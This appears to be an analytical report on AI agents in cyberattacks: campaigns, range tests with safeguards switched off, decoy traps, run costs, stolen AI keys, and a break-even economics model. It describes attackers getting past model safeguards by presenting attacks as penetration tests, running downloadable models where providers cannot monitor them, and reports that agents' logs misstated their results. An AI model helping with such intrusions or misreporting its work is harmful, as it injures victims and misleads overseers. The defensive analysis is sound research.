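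The six campaigns in the table, listed by date, are too few to establish a trend from agents assisting attackers to agents working autonomously, especially as the latest, React2Keys, relied on methods that scripts can carry out. The use of agents after a break-in does seem to have grown during the year, probably in part because attackers could use ARTEX instead of building such a system themselves.

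### Failures, totals and profits

Investigators rarely hear about attacks that fail. An agent that searches GitHub all day and finds nothing, or gets lost in a network and runs out of budget, leaves no victim to report it. The Chinese-linked group's attempt to build its own system is a rare exception, and Google knew of it because the group had used Gemini. A module in the Bissa files may be another, since it targeted a second software flaw and investigators found no sign that it led to a break-in. Without a count of failures, nobody can calculate an agent's success rate from these cases or tell whether the five-minute theft was typical or the best of many attempts.

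The total number of attacks is unknown for similar reasons, and an intrusion by an agent can look much like one by a person with good scripts. Investigators could identify the AI's part in the Bissa operation because they had the attacker's own records, which they got only because the attacker had left a server open. Google came across Recon the same way. Careful attackers are therefore probably under-represented among known cases. Some have also moved out of AI companies' view. SiliconANGLE reported that Google suspects one Chinese-linked group of running open-weight models, which anyone can download, inside its victims' cloud systems. A company that sells access to a model may notice customers using it for attacks, but it can't monitor a copy on somebody else's machine.

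The reports also don't describe comparable attacks carried out without AI. Several of the attackers were already active or skilled, and React2Shell would have produced many victims even without AI. To measure what agents added, a researcher would need to know how many break-ins the same people would have managed with scripts alone.

The largest gap in the economic evidence is the attackers' costs and profits. The reports count devices, credentials and tenants, which don't measure income, because a stolen key may be a duplicate, may expire, or may open nothing that anybody wants to buy. Victims' losses don't measure it well either, since a company can spend a great deal revoking credentials and investigating a break-in even if the thief earns nothing. Fadilpašić reported that the victims of React2Keys had paid for most of the campaign themselves. If so, the attackers' own spending would greatly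 understate what the campaign cost to run.

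## How capable are agents in tests, and what do they cost to run?

Controlled tests can show how often attacks fail and what they cost, because the researchers run the agent themselves and can track every attempt and the money spent. The researchers also choose the target, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the target was and what help the agent had.

### Finding planted secrets

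GitGuardian listed about 45 programs that attackers use to run AI agents, counting variants of the same program, and only four gave the agent a scanner for secrets, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), a sponsored article by the firm's Dwayne McDaniel. To test whether an agent needs a scanner, GitGuardian planted nine fake credentials in a simulated GitHub repository and gave the repository to a version of ARTEX without one.

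*ИИ больше не нужно учить взламывать. Он сам понимает, где искать пароли* (Antipov, 2026) reports a test in which an agent using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet ran 15 times on five differently worded tasks. Some tasks mentioned exposed secrets, while others asked only for a general security review of the repository. In nine runs the agent searched for secrets, starting after 6 to 13 seconds, and each time it found eight of the nine secrets in the repository. One was an AWS key that the researchers had deleted right after adding it, so it remained only in the repository's history.

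The agent found the same eight of nine credentials in all nine searches, so the results are closer to one success repeated than to nine separate ones. It missed a credential in a saved change that no longer belonged to any branch of the project. Eight out of nine is close to the 88% of known secrets that the most thorough scanner found in the 2023 academic test, though nine credentials in one repository are too few to rank agents against scanners. The script in Unit 42's experiment had also recovered a deleted key three years earlier. GitGuardian's test mainly shows that the lack of a scanner in 41 of the 45 frameworks does not stop agents from finding leaked credentials.

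In the other six runs, the agent never began a search. Over all 15 runs, it found 72 of a possible 135 credentials, or 53%. Antipov reports that the language model's restrictions kept the agent from trying the credentials it had found, and these restrictions may also explain some of the six runs without a search. The test covers only the first of the five stages between an exposure and a profit.

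### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether AI agents can complete a long attack from start to finish without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company network with weak defences. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in tests described in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

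AISI published its newest results on 1 December. Zero Energy, the range in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately include a way to break in. The table's counts for Zero Energy come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), and the other counts come from AISI and The Decoder.

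| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

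GPT-6 Astra began a twelfth attempt at Zero Energy, but an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped it.

Ten attempts are too few to measure small differences. Two models that each succeed a little under half the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons, so the improvement from 3 successes to 6 between versions of Mythos Preview could be partly luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the Zero Energy results, where GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and an earlier model from the same company never succeeded. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times out of 12 only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is probably higher than that.

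The test conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, which should block many such requests in public use. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), nobody acted as a security team, and a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, that advantage evidently wasn't enough on its own.

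In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reported that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now. The headline gives the time of the quickest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes. The other 11 runs took longer.

Zero Energy is a harder problem than many attackers in real campaigns have faced. The agent had to find its own way through a hardened network, whereas an attacker with a live administrator's key can skip much of that work. A model that fails the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, may therefore still be dangerous to someone who has leaked a key. Tests on cloud accounts are closer to the case of a leaked key.

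### Tests on cloud accounts

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI staff used several models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of their own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The copy had the same defences as the real platform but held no real data. The team assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data or credentials.

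The test used three methods: a coding agent read the platform's source code and reported problems, an agent explored the running system by itself, and a security researcher directed the model and approved each action. The second and third methods both found a previously unknown misconfiguration that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. Exploiting it took five consecutive steps. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in model use, and the whole project cost less than £1,000.

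Staff time cost much more than model use. Having the model read the source code took the least effort to set up but the most human time overall, because the model reported many problems as serious that weren't. Some were deliberate compromises, and the platform already guarded against others elsewhere. Only experienced engineers could tell these from real problems. A criminal can check a reported weakness more cheaply by trying to exploit it, although each attempt risks setting off an alarm.

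AISI found this weakness in a working system, so the result is better evidence about ordinary companies than a test on a cyber range. But it covers only one organisation's platform, and a team of specialists set up the agents and investigated the leads.

Tracebit, a firm that sells decoys for catching intruders, ran more attempts against an easier target. *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes its tests of AntiFox, a variant of ARTEX, in a replica of an AWS account. The agents started with limited permissions, and the account contained ways to gain more or to reach protected data. They achieved a confirmed objective in 58 of 60 runs. Tracebit then added nine traps, including a fake security report that described genuinely vulnerable parts of the account as honeypots, and the agents succeeded in 11 of 59 runs. The table lists the results for each model.

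| Model | Runs that reached an objective | Median time to the first objective |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 5 of 9 | 48 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 of 10 | 19 minutes |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 of 10 | 39 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 34 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 of 10 | 12 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 10 | none |

GPT-6 Astra, which completed Zero Energy in every finished attempt, never succeeded in the runs with traps. Its safeguards alone don't seem to explain this. Only two of the 60 runs without traps failed, so if Tracebit split those runs evenly among the same six models, each model succeeded at least eight times out of ten. In that case, the traps stopped GPT-6 Astra, either by misleading it or by making it refuse to continue. The four Chinese models succeeded in 10 of 39 runs with traps, and the two OpenAI models in 1 of 20. Tracebit sells this kind of trap, and its figures don't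 show whether attackers who knew about the traps would still fall for them.

The median times are limited evidence. Those for GPT-5.6 Cyber and Kimi K3 each come from a single successful run. The medians also exclude all failed runs, some of which might have succeeded with more time.

### How a test differs from a defended network

Each of these tests was easier for the agent in some way than an intrusion into a well-defended company would be. Tracebit had made sure there were weaknesses to find. AISI started its cloud agents with a researcher's access and ran its range agents on models without safeguards. In a range, an agent can also act suspiciously for hours and fail repeatedly without consequence, whereas on a live network each failed login gives anyone who may be watching another chance to notice.

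AISI's cloud exercise gives limited evidence of how much monitoring helps. A basic commercial detection system flagged none of the agents' activity, but a more advanced one flagged some of it as abnormal, including repeated attempts to use credentials. A company with only the basic system would have been hardly better defended than a test range with no security team, at least until someone looked through the logs.

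Some real conditions are easier than the test. Zero Energy's designers had tried to make it secure, while real companies accumulate old test accounts and forgotten keys. Most attackers also don't need to get into one particular network, so an agent that breaks into only one company in ten can still be worth running if attempts are cheap.

Tests have one important advantage over incident reports because researchers can check whether the agent succeeded. Agents don't always describe their results accurately. Antipov reports that Amazon investigated several campaigns to steal AI keys and could not independently confirm everything the attackers' agents had written in their logs.

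### What sets the price of a run

Companies that offer language models charge by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word, so the cost of a run depends on the price per token and the number of tokens the agent uses. Token use grows faster than the number of steps because the model rereads the record of its earlier work at each step. If every step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, the model processes about 10 million tokens in a run of 100 steps and about 40 million in a run of 200. Real bills rise less steeply because companies charge less for text the model has just read and agent software shortens old records, but a long intrusion is still much more expensive than several short ones.

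Failed attempts add to the cost of each success. If every attempt costs the same, the average cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. The later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, or about 1.7 attempts per success. A model that succeeds three times out of ten needs about 3.3. A more reliable model can therefore halve an attacker's cost per success even if the price per token stays the same.

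Spending more on a weak model often doesn't help. AISI plotted how many of the 32 steps in The Last Ones each model completed as it used more tokens, up to 100 million. According to The Decoder's description of the chart, older models such as GPT-4o levelled off early. A model that never succeeds has no price per success, however cheap it is to run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded at Zero Energy.

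GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run there cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9, or less than $10 an hour. The slower runs probably cost more. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that also held for attacks on networks, the same run would cost less than $4 by the end of 2027. The cost could fall more slowly, though, because benchmarks mostly consist of short questions, while an intrusion may need a model to keep track of its work over hundreds of steps. Attackers who keep switching to the newest and strongest model won't see their costs fall at this rate either.

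### Agents and human experts

Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, estimated from AISI's data that in April 2026 a human expert would complete The Last Ones more cheaply, quickly and reliably than Claude Mythos Preview. The estimate was reasonable because the model failed seven times out of ten, and the cost of each success has to include the cost of the failed attempts.

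The December results reverse it for at least some work. At an illustrative $100 an hour, the 20 hours AISI allows an expert for The Last Ones would cost $2,000, the same as 40 runs at $50 each. An expert would probably need longer for Zero Energy, the harder of the two exercises.

The 20 hours of human work in this comparison are an estimate, and nobody seems to have timed people on Zero Energy. A professional tester also decides what matters to the client and explains it, which AISI's engineers had to do themselves when they used models. Criminals have less use for that work because they want access, so comparing cost alone fits their situation better than a defender's.

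AISI's cloud exercise is the best evidence of how agents and experts work together. The agent exploring alone and the researcher directing a model found the same hidden route. AISI concluded that the two methods that needed more human preparation gave more useful results. An attacker without a researcher's expertise may get less from the same model for the same money, though frameworks such as ARTEX do some of the preparation.

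### The models that attackers choose

Attackers seem to care about price. The FBI reported that Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX systems researchers could examine, and that DeepSeek's Flash family, which is built for low cost, made up most of the use. The bureau said the models were capable enough, relatively cheap, and showed no visible safeguards when users presented their attacks as penetration tests, but it didn't say which reason mattered most. The lack of safeguards may matter as much as price, because a model that refuses to attack is no use to a criminal even if it's free.

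Tracebit's test supports the first reason. If the 60 runs without traps were evenly split, all four Chinese models reached their objective at least eight times out of ten. The strongest models are necessary for a network like Zero Energy, but probably not for a cloud account with a leaked key and excessive permissions. The cheapest models may be good enough for the exposures that attackers encounter most often.

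Attackers can also download some of these models and run them on rented machines. Bitsight, a threat intelligence company, studied thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. It found that mentions of downloadable models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply, according to *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026). AI companies can't monitor these copies, but the attacker has to pay for the machine unless it belongs to a victim.

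Forum posts are an uncertain measure of what criminals do. AI-related discussion grew by 45% over the period while mentions of ransomware fell by 49%. Police takedowns and moves to closed channels probably explain part of that fall, so it is weak evidence that ransomware itself halved.

### Stolen accounts and who pays

Attackers can avoid paying for a commercial model by using somebody else's account. In May, Google described how state-backed groups and criminals got premium access by pooling accounts, abusing free trials and replacing accounts as companies closed them. This saves money and hides who is making the requests. A Chinese-linked group that targets governments in Asia was sharing the cost of several companies' models this way.

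Other attackers steal their access to AI. Morris reports in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that by September, Google was seeing growing demand for compromised AI accounts and developers' credentials, and prices on underground markets had more than doubled in 2026. In one case, an intruder used a leaked GitHub token to switch on AI services and powerful computers in a victim's cloud account, then tried to obtain more graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. Permiso recorded the same kind of theft on its decoy key.

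Bitsight found a seller on a restricted criminal forum offering an autonomous penetration-testing tool that has no model of its own. Buyers supply stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, and the keys' owners pay for each scan. More than a million AI keys leaked on public GitHub in 2025, and the tool's scans may find more. Bitsight expects criminals to start selling stolen keys specifically for use in tools like this one.

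The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight could not verify. That is more than five per machine, and AISI's experience with over-reported problems suggests that many would be minor or wrong. Pogorelec writes that the arrangement also sidesteps the AI companies' safety training, but stolen keys alone can't do that, because they give access to models with the same training as those behind paid accounts. With a stolen key, the company sees the victim's name on the account, and closing it costs the attacker nothing.

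Low prices also come from resellers. One advertised models at around ten cents per million tokens. It charged $0.053 per million input tokens for GLM, about 1/21 of the $1.12 charged by the model's maker. At Epoch AI's rate of decline, official prices would take about 14 months to fall that far. The low price looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove theft, because anyone can download GLM and the reseller might be running it on its own or rented machines.

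### What account holders have lost

Individual victims have mostly described losses in the hundreds of dollars. On 16 October an intruder got into an old system at OpenCode, which makes an AI coding agent. Customers of its optional online service, Console, had stored keys there for the AI companies they used. OpenCode told the affected 1.4% of Console users to revoke those keys.

Several of these users then described charges they hadn't made, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). One reported $281 on an OpenAI key and $168 on an Anthropic key. Another reported losing $1,700, a third $400, and a fourth about €200, after which Google suspended that user's project. These losses are self-reported, and OpenCode has said only that the keys may have been exposed. People who lost nothing had no reason to post, so the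 figures are a poor guide to the average victim's loss.

Owners can't limit this kind of loss from within Console. Its spending budgets count only requests that pass through OpenCode, while a thief with a copy of the key sends requests directly to the AI company. Deleting the key from Console doesn't revoke it.

OpenCode connected the breach to "a large-scale distillation attack" but did not explain the connection. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which takes a very large number of requests. Some of the campaigns Google is fighting have sent more than 100 million prompts through thousands of stolen or fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said in September that the labs behind such campaigns reach its models partly through keys that others have harvested. So people who use AI agents to search for leaked credentials are competing for stolen access with buyers who don't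 want to break into anything.

### Does stolen access matter if models are cheap?

The cost of running an agent matters very little for a single intrusion. An attacker who expects to earn thousands of dollars from a company won't be put off by a $50 run, let alone one on a cheap Chinese model. Finding and checking leaked keys doesn't require a paid model. In Bitsight's example, the attackers use stolen keys to cover the cost of an AI-run search for weaknesses, but the search would continue without the keys at a slightly higher cost.

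A thousand runs at $50 each cost $50,000, which is a lot for a small group when most of the runs will find nothing. An attacker with stolen keys can run agents against targets that would not be worth paying for, because the victim's account is charged for these attacks on other people's systems. The $1,700 that one OpenCode user reported would buy 34 runs at Zero Energy's price.

Black-market prices have risen while computing has become cheaper everywhere else, so criminals probably want more than cheap computing. They are more likely to want the strongest models, which can't be downloaded, and accounts that don't lead back to them. Demand from distillers probably pushes prices up as well. A downloadable model is a good substitute for attackers who need neither a top model nor someone else's account.

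Revoking every stolen AI key would therefore make some campaigns more expensive, mainly large ones that use the best commercial models, but it would not stop an attacker who runs DeepSeek on a rented machine. A key worth a few dollars to its buyer can cost its owner hundreds or thousands of dollars, and the owner may also lose use of the account while the AI company investigates.

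## How do agents change what an attacker can expect to gain?

Examining a leaked key or an open service is worthwhile for an attacker only if the expected gain exceeds the cost of looking. Agents lower that cost, and a short formula shows when the saving matters.

### The break-even value

Let p be the chance that an exposure is live and useful, v what the attacker would earn from it in that case, and c the cost of examining it. The expected gain from one exposure is

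p × v − c

so the exposure is worth pursuing only if v exceeds c/p, the break-even value. The attacker pays c for every exposure but earns v only from the useful ones. When few are useful, a small saving on each examination becomes a large saving per success.

In an invented example, one exposure in a hundred is useful (p is 1%) and a person spends $20 worth of time examining each. The attacker spends an average of $2,000 per success, so the search is worthwhile only if a success is worth more than that. If an agent does the same reading for $0.20, the break-even value falls to $20. Both costs are plausible, since $20 pays for 12 minutes of a person's time at $100 an hour, and $0.20 pays for reading about 180,000 tokens at the official price of the Chinese model GLM.

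Scanners had already lowered the break-even value by raising p. If a scanner filters out the dead keys at almost no cost, perhaps one in ten of the rest is useful, and a person's break-even value is $200. An agent lowers that to $2. This is still a hundredfold drop, but the only exposures it makes newly profitable are worth between $2 and $200, so the attacker needs a great many of them to gain much.

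The formula leaves out the cost, e, of using the access and turning it into money, which attackers pay only when an exposure proves useful. Including it makes the expected gain p × (v − e) − c and the break-even value e + c/p. If e is $500, the same fall in c lowers the break-even value only from $2,500 to $520, and no further fall in c can bring it below $500.

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) started from nearly the same condition. He counted every cost, including those of finding victims and cashing in, and averaged the gain over all attacks, including failed ones. He called cost "the principal brake on attacker effort", because if attacks were free, criminals would attack every target all the time. Agents lower the cost of attacks, though not to zero, so cost limits attackers less.

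### Small organisations

Suppose an attacker can choose among 1,000 exposures at large organisations and 100,000 at small ones. In each group, one in a hundred is useful, and a useful exposure is worth $10,000 at a large organisation and $200 at a small one. The table shows what the attacker would do under four sets of invented costs.

| Cost of examining one exposure | Cost of using each success | Exposures worth examining | Victims | Attacker's expected gain |
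|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | none | 1,000 | 10 | $80,000 |
| $0.20 | none | 101,000 | 1,010 | $279,800 |
| $20 | $500 | 1,000 | 10 | $75,000 |
| $0.20 | $500 | 1,000 | 10 | $94,800 |

If using the access costs nothing, cheap examination multiplies the attacker's gain by 3.5 and the number of victims by 101, and all the additional victims are small organisations. If each success still takes $500 of skilled work, the gain rises by only 26% and small organisations are still not worth attacking. Their safety therefore depends more on the cost of using access than on the cost of examination.

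Some small organisations are also worth more to an attacker than they appear. An IT supplier with five employees may hold credentials for fifty customers' systems. An outsider couldn't tell this from the supplier's website, but an agent could learn it by reading the supplier's files.

Attackers are quick to target software for small organisations. OpenEMR, a free system for patient records, serves an estimated 100,000 medical providers, and in November 2026 researchers published more than 100 flaws in it. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on software flaws, placed decoy copies of OpenEMR in seven countries. Attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving official numbers. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from only 12 internet addresses.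 Scripts could have carried out all of these attacks, so the case is evidence of attackers' interest in such software but not of what agents add.

### Coming back every day

Cheap examination also makes repeat visits worthwhile. On a repeat visit, p is the chance that something useful has leaked since the last one. If an organisation leaks one useful credential a year, a daily visit has about a 1 in 365 chance of finding a new one. To justify the visits, the credential would have to be worth more than $7,300 at $20 a visit, but only more than $73 at $0.20 a visit.

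Strangers tried the honeytokens on GitHub within minutes, which shows that scripts already search it continuously. Agents matter more for places that scripts cover poorly, such as old documents, unusual file types and small companies' websites. Owners who take a week to correct a mistake there have often been lucky so far, but an attacker who checked daily would be more likely to find it first.

Continuous searching has diminishing returns, though. Herley asked why a script that finds dozens of victims one day should find dozens more the next. The first thorough search finds years of old leaks, and later searches find only new ones. That first search could yield a lot, because owners leave so many credentials working for years. Attackers may therefore earn more in the first year or two of cheap agents than they can later.

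### Why most people escape attack

Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, tried to explain why most internet users get through each year unharmed. Security experts often say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link, which is true when a determined attacker has chosen one victim and will keep looking until he finds that link. But an attacker who goes after millions of people has to make a profit on average, and can't afford to look for each person's weakness.

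The 2011 version of *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* gives the example of a dog's name, which some people use as their bank password. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. In the formula, v may be high for a few victims, but p is tiny and c is the cost of researching a stranger.

Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims, from those that take effort for each victim. An attacker who makes that effort reaches far fewer people, and so needs victims worth more than average. This works only if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can tell who they are.

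Profitable targets are difficult to pick out. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley considers a case in which one target in 10,000 would be profitable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed to break even. The attacker must then find signs that are 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the others. A mammogram is positive about 14.5 times as often in women with breast cancer as in women without it, and an attacker with a test that good would still lose money.

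If an attack costs a hundredth as much, the attacker needs only one success in 2,000 attempts, and the signs have to be just five times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. A test as good as a mammogram would be more than enough. Better judgement by an agent would help too, but the lower cost alone is enough to make target selection easy where it was hopeless before.

Agents make such attacks cheap per victim, so the explanation no longer holds for some of the people attackers used to ignore. It still holds wherever the remaining cost exceeds what the attacker can gain from the victim. The attacks still aren't scalable in Herley's sense, because each additional victim uses more tokens.

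### Language models and less valuable targets

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for language models. In its formula, an attacker's gain is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a software flaw and building an attack on it. Because attackers pay that cost upfront, they have preferred software with millions of users. They have also treated all victims alike, for example by locking everybody's files and demanding a ransom. Attacks have rarely been both widespread and tailored to the victim.

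Carlini and colleagues tested the argument on 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code and reported flaws in 54. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 19 were real, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, not counting the checking. For comparison, companies with millions of users paid an average reward of $501 for reports of this type of flaw. The researchers concluded that attacking such small programs was probably not yet profitable.

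That was in May 2025. If the price of the same level of performance has since fallen 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for benchmarks, the same search would cost about $5 in December 2026. Checking the 54 reports by hand would then be by far the largest expense. The model could not check them itself in 2025, but agents that complete whole attacks on test networks probably can for many flaws.

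The paper also explains why unreliable models are still useful to criminals. If a tenth of the attempts fail because the model has imagined a flaw, the attacker loses about a tenth of the value. A defender who receives the same false reports has to pay an engineer to rule them out. Carlini and colleagues limited their argument to criminals who want money, because they thought state-backed groups already had the resources for in-depth attacks.

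### From finding to profit

At the first of the five stages, finding, agents have made little difference for keys with a recognisable format, but they help more with passwords in ordinary text. Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company, with a conventional tool and with language models. The tool found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its findings were correct. A language model found more than 600, and over 95% of its findings were correct. The tool cost $1.50 to run and the cheapest models cost $60 to $100, so the researchers calculated that the model was the better choice if a password was worth more than $0.40. The emails are more than 20 years old, and people send fewer passwords by email now.

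The difference was larger in some other languages. On translated emails, the tool found only 21 passwords in each of Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, while the model's results varied by no more than 6% between languages. Organisations that write in those languages may have had some protection from scanners without knowing it.

Checking whether a key is live hardly needs an agent, because a script can do it for a fraction of a cent. An attacker who uses an agent for this, as Dragos saw one do with ARTEX, probably gains convenience.

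So far, agents have most changed the work of figuring out what an exposure gives access to, which made up most of c when a person had to do the reading. The React2Keys attackers reportedly used AI to estimate the value of what they had stolen. Nobody has published the error rate of such estimates, but an attacker can tolerate many errors if each one wastes only tokens.

Agents have also changed how attackers use access, mainly where victims' systems differ from one another. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet control of five web servers, running different applications in four programming languages, and told it to alter each one to leak its users' passwords. Given the same instructions each time, it changed the right code on all five and correctly restarted four. A single script would have struggled with such different systems. A test on five freshly installed servers can't establish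 a success rate, but Microsoft's vault case showed the same flexibility in a real organisation.

Evidence is scarcest for the last stage, making money. Agents could increase v by working out what a particular victim would pay to protect. From one Enron employee's emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly inferred an affair with a colleague, the sort of secret a blackmailer looks for. Analyzing all 150 employees' emails this way would have cost several thousand dollars, or at least $20 per person, and the price will have fallen since. The blackmailer would still have to make a credible threat, collect the payment and hide where it went. None of the campaigns described in 2026 provides good evidence that agents have made those tasks cheaper.

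### What scripts manage without agents

The fastest known campaign against web servers automated the exploitation of known flaws in Next.js and React, two widely used tools for building websites. Red Hot Cyber's *Massive Cloud Cyberespionage* (2025) reports that the Beelzebub Research Team noticed the operation through a decoy server and described it in December 2025, calling it PCPcat. Underhill's *59K Servers Hacked in 48 Hours* (2025) reports that the attackers scanned about 91,000 servers in roughly 33 hours and compromised 59,128, a success rate of 64.6%.

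That rate is surprisingly high, given that fewer than one in a thousand of the Bissa scanner's targets yielded a confirmed break-in. The PCPcat attackers may have scanned only servers they already expected to be vulnerable, and the two counts may use different definitions of a compromise. A decoy registers only attacks on itself, so the total presumably comes from the attackers' own records. Even if that total is several times too high, the operation was very fast.

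*UAT-10608*, a report by the security research group Cisco Talos, describes a slower campaign that used React2Shell to compromise 766 servers in 24 hours. Once the attackers had found a vulnerable server, scripts collected its credentials without further manual work. The scripts collected database credentials from about 92% of the servers, private keys for logging in to other machines from 78%, Amazon cloud credentials from 26%, and live keys for the payment company Stripe from 11%.

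| Campaign | Servers or devices per day | Who or what read the stolen material | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCPcat | More than 29,500 | Not described | Underhill |
| React2Keys | About 1,900 | AI tools checked and valued it | CloudSEK and Faisal |
| The Talos case | 766 | The operator, with a search page and statistics | Cisco Talos |
| FortiGate | About 15 | Not described | Amazon |

Campaigns that used more AI didn't break in faster. The comparison is rough, because the flaws and the number of vulnerable machines differed, but it doesn't support the idea that attackers need agents for mass break-ins. Attackers don't need agents to make some money from the servers they break into either, because cryptocurrency mining works much the same way on every server. Cybersecurity Help's *Worm-driven TeamPCP campaign targets cloud environments for large-scale exploitation* links PCPcat to a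 group that mines cryptocurrency, extorts victims and deploys ransomware.

The Talos case shows the limits of scripts. The attackers had 10,120 files from 766 servers and had built a web page where the operator could search them and see statistics. If a person needed ten minutes to judge each server (an invented figure), judging them all would take 128 hours. PCPcat's 59,128 servers would take nearly 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, and many of the credentials would stop working before then. At $0.20 per server, an agent could examine all 59,128 for less than $12,000.

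Agents therefore seem to help attackers most with work that requires interpreting results. An attacker who added an agent to a script like PCPcat's would not break into more servers, but could make use of more of the ones they compromised.

AI can also create more openings for attackers who use only scripts. Check Point Research's *Inside GoBruteforcer* (2026) describes a network of infected machines that guesses passwords on Linux servers. It succeeds partly because people set up servers by copying AI-generated examples, which repeat the same common user names and weak default settings. Check Point Research estimates that more than 50,000 servers may be vulnerable. In the formula, these repeated defaults raise p for every attacker without changing c.

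### Rivals, buyers and errors

Competition could cancel part of the gain, because agents make examination cheaper for every attacker. If ten equally fast attackers examine the same key and only the first profits, each has a tenth of the chance a lone attacker would have, and the break-even value in the first invented example rises from $20 to $200. More attackers have a reason to join as long as the search is profitable, so competition may consume most of what agents save. It doesn't protect the key's owner, because one of the attackers still gets in.

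Attackers do compete to exploit the same flaws. Google tracked one that an AI research agent had discovered in software from the security company BeyondTrust. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its publication and five more within seven. Some targets can reward more than one thief, since two can copy the same database, but each thief reduces what a buyer would pay the others. Herley also pointed out that mass attacks are conspicuous, which alerts defenders and attracts rivals.

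An agent can't easily speed up the sale of access, because the seller has to find a buyer and persuade them that the access works. Access can also sell for very little. Herley cites a market that paid about $100 to $180 for a thousand infected computers in developed countries, or at most 18 cents each. An agent that cost $0.20 per computer would lose money there even if every computer were useful, so even cheap agents can cost too much for some kinds of target. Those prices are more than a decade old and apply to home computers, while access to a company's cloud account can be worth thousands of times as much.

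Thieves with stolen bank passwords faced a different limit. Banks can reverse a fraudulent transfer once somebody notices it, so the thieves needed people willing to receive the money and forward it by a method banks couldn't reverse. Herley thought the supply of such people limited the business more than the supply of passwords did. Cryptocurrency removes part of this obstacle, and mining or running AI models on a victim's account needs no buyer. Agents will probably increase profits from these uses first.

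Agents are also noisy. An agent that explores by trial and error leaves more traces than a person who knows where to look, and it can fall for traps. In Tracebit's tests, decoys cut the agents' success rate from 97% to 19%, which would raise the break-even value about fivefold. A hundredfold fall in the cost of an attempt would still outweigh that. Noise matters more to an attacker who wants one particular victim, or who needs to stay hidden for months, than to one who can move on to the next company.

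Mistakes reduce the saving. In May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a criminal group had used AI to build an attack on a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The group planned to use it on many targets, but Google thought that errors in how the attackers set it up probably interfered. Attackers who look for ready-made code also have to sort the real code from the fake, which adds to c. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, Peterson (2026) found that fake AI-written attack code had become common for well-known flaws, and that many of the repositories VulnCheck rejected contained no attack code at all.

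### The steady share of exploited flaws

So far, attackers don't seem to be exploiting a larger share of known software flaws, although they might be expected to if AI made attacks much more profitable. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that 100,222 flaws had received official numbers in 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%, according to VulnCheck. The company attributes most of the new flaws to researchers using AI, as Loupia (2026) also reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*.

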